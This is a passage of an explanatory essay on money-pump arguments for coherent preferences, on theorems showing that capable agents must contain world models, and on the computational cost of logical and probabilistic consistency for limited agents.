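| Z | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

X and Y are equally good for her on any roll up to 4, and X is better on a 5 or 6, so she should prefer X to Y. By the same reasoning, she should prefer Y to Z and Z to X, and the Upfront Money Pump then applies. But every gamble gives her a one-in-three chance of each cup. If she cares only about those odds, she will be indifferent among the three gambles and will reject the roll-by-roll comparison that produced the cyclic preferences.

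### The Allais choices

Gustafsson's version of Allais's problem uses larger prizes:

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2 but lottery 4 to lottery 3. This violates independence because the two pairs differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in a pair give the same prize.

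Yudkowsky's man with the switch had preferences like these and lost two pennies, but foresight would have saved him. If he expected to turn the switch back after tails, he would have left it alone. Gustafsson's pump needs a longer decision tree. The agent starts with a package that gives her lottery 3 if a fair coin lands heads and lottery 2 if it lands tails. She then faces these options:

- Pay $1 before the toss. She keeps the package, and the exploiter leaves.
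- Refuse, and wait for the coin to land.
  - On heads, she can keep lottery 3 or pay $2 to swap it for lottery 4.
  - On tails, she can keep lottery 2 or pay $2 to swap it for lottery 1.

With the usual preferences, she would pay for the swap on heads and also on tails. Refusing to pay the $1 therefore leads to lottery 4 or lottery 1, less $2. Before the toss, that combination offers a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, exactly the same as the package she already holds. She therefore does better to pay $1 now than $2 later for the same odds. But she could have kept the package for free by refusing every offer, so she has followed a dominated plan, one that leaves her $1 worse off however the coin and the lotteries turn out. A person who preferred lottery 3 to lottery 4 would want only the swap on tails, and that swap would improve her prospects.

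The same tree can also be used against agents with another well-known pattern of preferences, from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

The argument relies heavily on separability, which requires the agent, once the coin has landed heads, to choose between lotteries 3 and 4 as though tails had never been possible. If she could hold herself to a decision to refuse both swaps, she would lose nothing. Without assuming completeness, Gustafsson can rule out only an outright reversal, where someone prefers one option to another but prefers the second once the same third option is mixed into both. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern needs a stronger axiom that also forbids the preference from turning into indifference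 or a preferential gap. To get that axiom, Gustafsson has to assume completeness and transitivity as well.

### Paying to remove a tiny risk

Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. It concerns someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who would not accept any risk of death for the second bar. If she had a lottery that yields two bars with near certainty and death otherwise, she would pay some fixed sum, say ten cents, to have the two bars for sure. She would pay the same ten cents if the risk of death were one in a million, one in a trillion or smaller.

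In the other money pumps the agent pays for nothing, but here the exploiter has to remove a risk of death in return for her money. He can make that risk as small as he likes, but not zero. Gustafsson therefore needs a new premise, that it is irrational to pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in one's prospects. He concedes that this may be less plausible than the premise that it is irrational to pay for nothing. If the agent replies that death is infinitely bad, Gustafsson answers that she should then pay any finite amount to remove the risk, which he calls fanatical. That would be a strange way to live, but she wouldn't be wasting money, because by her own standards removing the risk is worth more than she pays.

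### Preferential gaps

Completeness matters more than the other axioms in this dispute, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the stronger version of independence all assume it. The test for a preferential gap between two options, such as Thornley's Fabergé egg and wedding album, is whether the agent still prefers neither after one is slightly improved. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out when tests of this kind reveal incomplete preferences, and conclude that such tests need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

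The simplest money pump against an agent with gaps in its preferences has two trades. The agent starts with the egg, swaps it for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg less a dollar. It loses a dollar without making a swap it had a preference against. But it doesn't prefer to make either swap, so nothing compels it to go along. If it stops at the album, the exploiter has only traded the album for the egg, which he may not have wanted to do. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone.

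The agent can avoid this exploitation by following Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, the agent will not accept the egg less a dollar. Since it doesn't prefer that to the album, it can keep the album without acting against any preference. Thornley shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows the offers in advance, reasons backwards and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the policy forbade an option because it was worse than the egg, and the only alternative was even worse. By transitivity, both would be worse than the egg, so the agent would have foreseen this and kept the egg.

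A short-sighted agent has less protection. It might choose the egg over the album without knowing that the album would have led to an offer of the egg plus a dollar. Thornley discusses this case in a comment on *Why not subagents*, a post in which Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to commit themselves to more complete ones. He attributes losses of this kind to the agent's ignorance. Gustafsson makes the same allowance for people who can't see the whole decision tree.

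Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the policy into a formal rule and proves that an agent following it never ends up with an outcome when it could have had one it prefers. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are still acceptable to it and picks any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier step. The result holds whether the agent reconsiders its plans at every step or reasons backwards. The proofs don't require fully transitive preferences, only that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. Petersen extends both results to cases with chance events, though for agents that reconsider, the chance of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

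One worry is that such an agent slowly fills in the gaps in its preferences as it turns options down, until it behaves as if they were complete. Petersen answers with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it prefers hay, since it may go to the bucket tomorrow. When options appear that the agent never imagined, the rule can fill in some gaps, but only up to a permanent limit set by the number of options the agent can't compare.

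A critic replied in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the rule only moves the whole process to the start, where the agent picks one of several acceptable plans and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Petersen answered that the choice remains open in a sense that matters for prediction. Offered the album, the egg, and the egg plus a dollar, the agent might take the album today and the egg plus a dollar tomorrow, which no strict preference could explain. The two were partly discussing different questions, since the critic wanted to know which preferences an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. Petersen's proofs address a narrower question, and show that gaps in an agent's preferences need not leave it worse off.

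### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson's strongest argument for completeness is a pump that is supposed to leave an agent with gaps no choice. The agent owns the egg. The exploiter makes four offers in turn, and accepting any of them ends the matter:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

An agent that refuses everything keeps the egg for free. But suppose it is cautious, meaning that it avoids any step that might leave it worse off and can't leave it better off. If it were offered the album for a fee, it might accept or refuse, because it can't compare the album less the fee with the egg. So it would accept an earlier offer to swap for free, rather than risk paying for the album later. When the exploiter demands $2, the agent is therefore choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and again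 it might choose either. So it pays $1 at the outset, since refusing might cost it $2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to the egg less $1.

An agent that follows Thornley's policy can refuse. After turning down the chance to keep the egg for $1, it will not pay $2. If it turns down the album, it will not later accept the album with a fee. It ends up with the egg or the album and pays nothing.

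Gustafsson's reply relies on separability. By the time the exploiter demands $2, the chance to pay $1 has gone, and he regards it as a sunk cost. Paying $2 would then be rational, since the agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg less $2. But refusing to pay $1 and then paying $2 is an irrational sequence, so if the payment isn't irrational, the refusal must be. He adds that a choice can't become rational or irrational because of what the agent actually does later, so refusing to pay $1 is irrational whatever happens next.

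Oddly, this means that an agent that is certain it will never pay the $2 must still pay $1 to protect itself against doing so. Gustafsson answers that the objection works only if separability is false. That may be a reason to doubt separability, at least for choices between options that the agent can't compare. The agent loses nothing by remembering what it has turned down, and doing so never makes it act against a preference.

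### A dominance argument without an exploiter

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, attack incompleteness without any trades. The paper, which now has the title *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, concerns which outcomes are better overall, not what one agent happens to prefer. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that an extra $1,000 in the artist's salary would not change this. A coin toss settles the careers of two people, Pat and Sam, in one of two ways:

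| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Pat an artist, Sam a banker | Pat a banker, Sam an artist |
| Matched | both artists, each with the extra $1,000 | both bankers |

Both people have an even chance of either career in each lottery, but the artist's life is slightly better in the matched one. The matched lottery therefore gives both people a better prospect, so it seems better overall. Yet if the two lives are incomparable, no possible result of the matched lottery is comparable with any possible result of the mixed one. Under a principle called Negative Dominance, one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second, so the matched lottery can't be better. Anyone who thinks the lives are incomparable must give up either Negative Dominance or the idea that what is better for everyone is better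 overall.

A similar conflict arises for a single agent. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that, under natural assumptions about the structure of incomplete preferences, Negative Dominance is incompatible with the independence axiom. Suppose an agent has two goods and does not prefer to gain four units of either one if it must lose two units of the other. A coin toss between these two trades would bring it one unit of each good on average. If a set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences, every function in the set may rank the toss above keeping what it has. The agent would then prefer the toss even though it prefers neither possible result to what it has now, which violates Negative Dominance.

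This is a real drawback of incompleteness. Tarsney and colleagues think that people who accept incomparability can give up Negative Dominance, and that this would be their most natural response. An agent that did so would sometimes prefer a lottery to an alternative without preferring any of the lottery's outcomes to that alternative. That preference is uncomfortable, but it wouldn't make the agent lose money.

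### Sticking to a plan

An agent could avoid every money pump that involves an exploiter by deciding at the start to refuse all offers and sticking to that decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues for it with the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions on a pizza. If she knows that a trader is trying to exploit her, she can refuse to trade, even for a topping she would like better at that moment.

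Gustafsson distinguishes several ways of being resolute and rejects them all. In the most direct one, the agent follows her plan even though, all things considered, she would now rather not. In the Upfront Money Pump, this means turning down the assistant professorship at the end even though she prefers it to the contract she holds. He thinks it is plainly irrational to act against one's overall preference at the moment of choice. She had a good reason to make the plan, since it let her avoid paying $20, but by the end nobody is asking her to pay.

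Another possibility is that adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she no longer wants the later trades. Gustafsson replies that if she has to abandon her circular preferences to be safe, there was something wrong with them, which is his point. A third possibility is that adopting the plan makes her unable to depart from it. He objects that this gives her an option the original problem didn't contain, and that we could charge her enough for it that she would refuse.

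She might also care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. She would then prefer "A, as planned" to "C, against my plan", so refusing C would not be a sacrifice. Gustafsson doubts that merely having made a plan gives anyone a reason to follow it once the original reasons are gone. Some proponents describe the concern for keeping to plans as a second-order preference that overrides the ordinary ones, but he holds that anything she cares about is already part of her overall preferences.

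These objections are about what is rational, and they are stronger against circular preferences than against gaps. To stay safe, the candidate with circular preferences must refuse something she strictly prefers, or become a person who no longer prefers it. An agent with gaps never has to do either, because keeping to its plan settles only choices that its preferences leave open. Gustafsson also considers this milder resoluteness, and objects that departing from such a plan would not be irrational. He may be right, but the agent is still free to keep to its plan, and it loses nothing if it does.

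### What exploitability shows

Following a dominated strategy is a broader fault than paying for what one could have kept, and the difference matters for the coherence argument. Gustafsson describes an endless series of offers, each of which adds to the agent's winnings. The agent may stop at any point, but if it accepts every offer, it must return all the money and pay something extra. Stopping after any number of offers is worse than stopping one offer later, and never stopping is worst of all. Every strategy is therefore dominated, even if the agent's preferences are impeccable and it just wants more money. Gustafsson concludes that missing a sure gain can't in general be a sign of irrationality, but that knowingly paying for nothing still can be.

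His arguments depend on the idea that whether someone is rational shouldn't be a matter of luck, so one possible situation in which her preferences would leave her worse off is enough to make them irrational. He isn't trying to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects, or that consistent ones are useful. A philosopher can accept his reasoning and still expect that someone with circular preferences will never actually lose money.

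Inconsistent preferences alone are not enough to predict an actual loss. The exploiter has to find out what the agent prefers and make the offers in the right order, and the agent has to keep the same preferences throughout. The exploiter must also have what he offers. In the Allais tree, he can collect his $1 only if the agent believes he could hand over a lottery with a $5 million prize. We can't learn from a decision tree whether people and animals run into such schemes, or whether advanced AI systems would avoid them.

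## What theorems prove about agents that succeed at many tasks

Money-pump arguments start from an agent's preferences and show that they could lead to a loss. Another family of theorems assumes that an agent performs well over a range of tasks and derives what it must have learned. These theorems don't rely on an axiom about rational preference or on someone trying to exploit the agent. They bear directly on reliability, but they mostly show that the agent must have knowledge of the world, and it is less obvious how much consistency this implies.

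### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is a device, such as a thermostat, that keeps a system steady. *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. Engineers had previously treated modelling the system as one option among many. The paper has over 1,700 citations, but people still debate whether it proves what its title claims, as *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes.

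Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state. Such a function can assign the same action to every state. Suppose a wine cellar stays steadiest with its vent shut, whatever the weather. The rule "keep the vent shut" regulates the cellar perfectly but contains no information about it. To show that success requires knowledge, a theorem must cover a set of tasks for which no single response always works.

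### Coping with changed environments

Richens and Everitt get this variety by changing the environment in which an agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis. They might force a variable to take a certain value, or do so only with some probability. They measure the agent's performance by its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result on the same task. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. A doctor faces this when she moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. She can't try random decisions on them, so to choose well she must already know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

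If an agent has no regret under any such change, its choices reveal a complete causal model of everything that affects its utility, including which variables influence which and how strongly. If the agent has a little regret, its choices reveal an approximate model. This model may omit weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to keep regret low.

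The proof works by finding the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a doctor can't tell which patients have an infection, must treat all of them or none, and thinks the two kinds of mistake equally bad. She should treat everyone if more than half are infected. Suppose an accident then infects some of the patients at random, and we ask what she would do for each possible share infected this way. If she starts treating once the accident has infected 37.5% of the patients, she is acting as if 20% of the others have the infection, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. If her choices are optimal, 20% is the true rate. We can ask the same question about a ward where every patient has had a vaccine. If the switching point is different, we can calculate how much the vaccine prevents infection, which is causal knowledge.

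The theorem has several conditions. The best choice must depend on the environment, which excludes the wine cellar. The agent's decision must not influence its utility by changing the environment. This excludes most tasks that involve a series of actions, though Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan have since extended the result to those. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments. A variable that affects the spread of the results, but not their average, may never change the best decision, so an optimal agent need not know about it. The most demanding condition is that the agent must cope with interference in every relevant variable, which few real agents have to do.

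### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe, and the agent has at least two actions. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model is a representation that predicts how the environment will respond to actions, and here it is a list of these transition probabilities.

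A sub-goal is a set of states or actions that the agent must bring about now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine by following a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, the robot should look for the engineer.

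The agent need not be perfect. For a failure rate δ, its chance of achieving any goal up to a certain depth must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's preferences or training.

They extract the transition probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. The robot succeeds if it presses the left button and then at most k of its next ten pushes open the door, or if it presses the right button and then more than k of them do. It can't influence how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely result. If k is 2, there is a 62% chance of more than two openings, so the right button is better. If k is 3, there is a 65% chance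 of at most three openings, so the left button is better. A perfect agent therefore switches to the left button when k reaches 3, and we can infer that the door opens about three times in ten. We learn this without looking inside the robot or watching it push the door.

An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong value of k, but it will still be fairly close to the right one. With a failure rate of 0.4, the robot could already press the left-hand button when k is 2, because the 38% chance of "at most two" is just over six-tenths of the 62% chance of "more than two". It could not do so when k is 1, because the chances are then 15% and 85%. We would therefore estimate the probability at 0.2 or 0.3.

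In general, if P is the true probability, P̂ is the estimate and n is the greatest depth at which the agent is competent, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5, the agent has no failures and the depth is 51, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. Lowering it to 0.01 requires n − 1 = 5,000, or a depth of 5,001. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one to make the attempt and one for its result, and the button takes one more, so these depths correspond to 25 and 2,500 attempts. The bound is loose for very good agents. A perfect agent's switching point is always within one attempt of the true average, so 25 attempts are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.04.

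Even an agent that often fails must learn about its world. If it achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound still falls to 0.1 at a depth of 501. But the theorem guarantees much less knowledge of rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound at a depth of 51 is 0.02, twice that probability. An agent that meets the standard could therefore act as if a one-in-a-hundred accident never happened, which is a serious gap if reliability depends on avoiding such accidents.

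The questions can also be much simpler. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, uses goals with only two alternative sequences, such as opening the door with one push or failing several times in a row. If a push opens the door with probability 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343, so a perfect robot would choose them over one success. Four have a probability of 0.24, so it would then choose the success. Both choices are consistent only with a probability of opening the door between about 0.28 and 0.32.

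Richens and colleagues also compare the two theorems and find that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. In an unchanged environment, a sailor needs to know only that low barometer readings and storms go together. If somebody may have tampered with the barometer, she also needs to know that the reading doesn't cause the storm.

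### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. For the most experienced agents, raising the depth from 10 to 50 roughly halved the error, but raising it to 600 lowered it only to 0.031. The remaining error was presumably in what the agents had learned, so further queries could not correct it.

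All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the theorem's condition. The method still worked as long as they did well on average. This is encouraging, because real agents are unlikely to meet a condition that covers every goal.

But these agents had explicit world models. They learned transition probabilities from experience and used them to plan, although the method had access only to their choices. The experiment therefore shows that we can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one by becoming competent. Richens and colleagues rely on the proof for that claim.

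### When fixed rules are enough

At a depth of 1, the error bound is infinite. A second theorem shows that this is because short-sighted agents don't need a world model, not because the proof misses one they have. If an agent is optimal for every goal that its next step will decide, but has no guarantee of success at longer goals, its choices put no limits on any transition probability.

The proof uses the fact that such an agent needs only a list of the best action for each state and each set of target states. Suppose a vending machine has two buttons, and both release a random drink with the same odds. Always pressing the left one is optimal for someone who wants a cola, whether the chance of getting one is 1% or 99%. More generally, if all actions have the same effects, every list is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so we can't infer the probabilities from the list.

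We can read this as a precise condition under which fixed rules suffice. If the next step decides every goal, an agent with the right rules does as well as any agent could, and the rules need not encode how likely anything is. But when actions differ in their effects, the rules must specify the better one, so a designer or a training process must have found out which it is. A world with 20 states also has over a million possible sets of targets, so having a rule for each set the agent will receive is practical only if there are few of them.

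Fixed rules may also be enough for a single distant goal, because the main theorem concerns agents that are competent at many goals. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), in a world with n states and m actions, the best policy for one reward reveals n log m bits about that world. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A world model has to describe the results of all 100 combinations of state and action, so the policy gives, on average, less than half a bit about each.

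Rules that optimise only the next step lose this protection when success depends on the whole sequence of choices. The nearest-neighbour heuristic, for example, minimises the distance to the next city, but the length of a fifty-city tour depends on all fifty choices.

### Good average performance and hidden states

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes low average regret over a given set of tasks instead of a guarantee for every goal, and it also allows agents that sometimes choose at random. The proof treats knowledge of the world as a series of bets. Suppose an event has a 75% chance of happening. An agent that always bets on it wins 75% of the time. If the agent bets the wrong way with probability 0.03, it wins 73.5% of the time, so its regret, the shortfall relative to the best possible result, is 2%. Conversely, an agent with an average regret of 2% on such bets can't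 bet the wrong way more than 3% of the time.

Cifuentes extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random, but still requires the guarantee to hold for every goal, with a failure rate below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that answered every either-or question by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet we would learn nothing from its answers.

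Nayebi's approach also covers environments the agent can only partly observe. The agent then bets on future observations, such as whether the alarm will sound if it opens a certain door. An agent with low regret must get most of the clear cases right. But simple bets reveal only which result it should consider more likely, and the same bets can be right in two environments with different probabilities. To find the probabilities, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, much as the traveller's choices between Bangkok and a lottery revealed her utilities. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 1%, the typical error in the probabilities is at most 0.15.

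If nearly every bet in the set has the same answer, an agent can do well by always giving that answer, like the constant policy that undermined the good regulator theorem. Nayebi therefore requires the set to contain enough clear cases of both answers.

Cifuentes also proves a result for partly observed environments, but it depends on an unusual kind of goal, one that refers to the true state of the world and has no deadline. After pressing the right button, the agent can therefore wander at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may succeed without ever learning that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if time mattered. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

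### What an agent has to remember

When an agent can't see everything, the same observation may call for opposite actions on different occasions. Nayebi proves that an agent with low enough regret must distinguish these occasions in its memory. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for agents that work in several environments without knowing which one they are in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, and every nearly optimal route passes through that state, a nearly optimal agent must arrive there with different memories in each environment. Their proof that these memories can be used to recover how the environment works also assumes that the memories are good enough to predict the value of each action for a set of test goals.

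This was tested in a small maze called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent's goal is either the upper or the lower end. In half the cases, the controls for up and down are swapped. The agent knows its goal but not whether the controls are swapped, and nothing in the corridor reveals this. Picking a direction at random and sticking to it succeeds half the time.

| Agent | Success rate |
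|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 |
| Recurrent network, sees past states | 0.75 |
| Recurrent network, sees past states and actions | 0.78 |
| Short window of recent states and actions | 0.88 |
| No memory, but knows whether controls are swapped | 1.00 |

When the agents first reached the fork, Yamin and colleagues could not tell from the agents' internal states whether the controls were swapped. After an agent with memory had tried one direction and come back, the researchers could tell at least 97% of the time. For the agent without memory, they still did no better than chance.

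The theorem explains why an agent without memory can't do better than 0.5 in this maze, but not the score of 0.19. Yamin and colleagues attribute that score to conflicting training signals, which often left the agent dithering at the fork. Training problems probably also lowered the recurrent networks' scores, since one that had information about whether the controls were swapped still scored only 0.78.

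ForkWorld also shows that a simple rule can be enough. The agent presses the button for the direction it wants and, if it moves the wrong way, goes back and presses the other one. This rule uses one fact about the past and calculates no probabilities, but it meets the theorem's requirement because that fact is the one that matters. The theorems therefore rule out only heuristics that discard information needed for success.

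### Knowledge without consistency

These results concern information that someone could extract from an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown how the agent uses its world model, or what it knows in any deeper sense. A huge table listing the right first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. Their conclusion that there is "no model-free path" to general agents is about what a competent agent ends up containing. It leaves open whether developers should build in a world model or let one develop during training.

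The environments are also much more forgiving and stable than the real world. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the agent can always return to an earlier state and try again, and the transition probabilities never change. They conclude that no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks in an environment whose workings can't be learned. This supports part of Gigerenzer's case against relying on detailed models in open worlds, but the limit applies to every agent, including those that use heuristics.

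An agent can also succeed without learning about things its tasks never test. Nayebi's further example is knowledge of what would have happened under a different choice. Suppose a drug and a placebo each cure half of all patients. An agent could know both cure rates exactly and choose perfectly between the treatments without knowing whether the patients who recovered on the drug would also have recovered on the placebo.

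Competence makes an agent's beliefs somewhat coherent, because estimates that are all close to the truth must also roughly agree with each other. But an agent with a moderate failure rate can still contradict itself. Suppose a door opens on exactly half of all pushes, and we ask a robot with a failure rate of 0.4 about its next ten pushes. It may switch buttons at 6 when we ask how often the door will open, and also at 6 when we ask how often it will stay shut. It then acts as if opening and staying shut each had a probability of 0.6, like the agent that bought both rain tickets. The contradiction shrinks as the robot becomes competent at longer goals, because both estimates must approach 0.5.

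There is no such result for values. The representation theorems derive a utility function from an agent's preferences, whereas the theorems in this section assume goals set from outside and concern only how well the agent achieves each one. They don't restrict how the agent would choose among goals for itself. A travel assistant could know every timetable and reach any destination as reliably as possible, yet still trade time against money as inconsistently as the one that lost its employer £80.

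## How much consistency a limited agent can afford

The coherence theorems don't account for the time and memory that thinking takes. A coherent agent has to notice every conflict among its beliefs and accept everything that follows from them. No real agent has enough time or memory to do that, so the practical question is how much coherence is worth the effort and what to aim for instead of full coherence.

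### Counting the work

Suppose someone knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig work out how long it would take to check every pair of these 3,000 beliefs for contradictions. With n beliefs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which here is 4,498,500. They estimate that at one second per pair, the job would take over six years of eight-hour days. It would actually take about 156 such days, and a computer could do it in seconds.

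Consistency is hard to check mainly because beliefs can agree in pairs and still conflict as a group. Suppose a hotel clerk believes that Anna or Ben has the spare key, that Anna doesn't have it, and that Ben doesn't have it. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but not all three. The simplest way to find such conflicts is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. Ten propositions have 1,024 combinations, and n propositions have 2ⁿ. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used the example of 138 propositions, which have about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ combinations. A computer that had started at the Big Bang and checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton would still be working. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more propositions in the same time.

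There are better methods than truth tables, but probably none that is always fast. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The problem of deciding whether a set of such statements can all be true, called "satisfiability", is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. For statements that use "all" and "some" freely, no algorithm, fast or slow, gives the right answer in every case.

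Credences raise a similar problem. A full set of credences over 30 yes-or-no propositions needs about a billion numbers, one for each combination. A Bayesian network saves space by recording only which propositions directly influence which. If none has more than three direct influences, 240 numbers are enough, and they always describe coherent credences. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that inference, which means working out the credence the network implies for a particular claim, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. Arkes and colleagues cite both results as being about checking for consistency. The results are about inference, but the two problems are closely related. Suppose we build a network with a coin toss for each of the clerk's propositions, plus one proposition that is true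 only if all his beliefs are. This last proposition has a credence above zero only if his beliefs are consistent.

These hardness results concern worst cases, so a method may still be fast on most of the problems an agent meets. Engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems with many thousands of propositions when they verify computer chips. An agent can also restrict what it stores. If it keeps only plain facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C", checking them is fast, but it can't record that Anna or Ben has the key when it doesn't know which. The choice of method matters too. It's obvious that 31 guests can't each have their own room in a 30-room hotel, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, a technique behind many automated theorem provers, needs proofs of facts like this that grow exponentially with the number of rooms. Some other standard proof systems have short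 proofs of them.

### Unknown consequences

Coherence also requires an agent to know everything that follows logically from its beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a coherent agent must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A credence of 10% is sensible for someone who hasn't calculated the digit, but it is incoherent and so exposes her to a Dutch book.

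One response is to limit how far the agent must reason. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (2018) sorts beliefs into levels. Level 0 contains only what the agent has explicitly stored, and each higher level adds conclusions drawn from the level below. A designer can stop at whatever level the agent has the resources to compute. But this doesn't settle how confident the agent should be about claims it hasn't derived.

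### Getting closer to coherence

The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel hold that an agent's credences should be as close to coherent as possible. They measure closeness by the distance to the nearest coherent credences. For the agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, these are 0.5 and 0.5. If it moves halfway there, to 0.55 and 0.55, a bookmaker who sells it both $1 tickets is guaranteed a profit of 10 cents instead of 20.

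The move also makes the agent more accurate, whether or not it rains. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, takes the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), squares it and adds up the results. Here the score falls from 0.52 to 0.505, and it would fall to 0.5 if the agent became fully coherent. De Bona and Staffel prove that, for a range of measures, moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences always improves accuracy. Finding those credences may take too much computation, but small repairs still help. For example, making the credences in rain and no rain add up to 1 lowers the total Brier score even if the agent's other credences remain incoherent.

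A more coherent person is not necessarily more accurate. Arkes and colleagues compare someone who is 99% sure that HIV doesn't cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does with someone who is 99.9% sure that it does and 1% sure that it doesn't. The second person's credences are incoherent because they add up to 100.9%, but they are much closer to the truth than the first person's coherent ones. By one estimate, some 330,000 people died because the South African government of Thabo Mbeki acted on a belief like the first person's and failed to provide timely treatment.

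In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic finds the argument about guaranteed losses convincing but objects to ranking people's rationality by their distance from coherence. In his example, two people each spread their credence, which should total 1, over every possible bias of a coin. They toss the coin once, and each multiplies their credence in each bias by the chance that a coin with that bias would give the observed result.

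| Person | Total before the toss | Total after tails | Total after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| B | 3.14 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

B starts closer to coherence and remains closer if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, A becomes perfectly coherent and overtakes B. Both people respond to the evidence in the same way, so luck determines which of them ranks higher.

In this example, neither person moves further from coherence. The reversal also depends on leaving out the last step of Bayes' rule, which rescales the probabilities to total 1. Babic omits this step because it would erase the incoherence he wants to track. But without it, even a coherent person who gave every bias equal weight would have probabilities totaling only 1/2 after one toss. The example is therefore a good reason not to combine this way of updating with a ranking by distance, but a weaker reason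 to doubt that reducing incoherence is worthwhile.

### Logical induction

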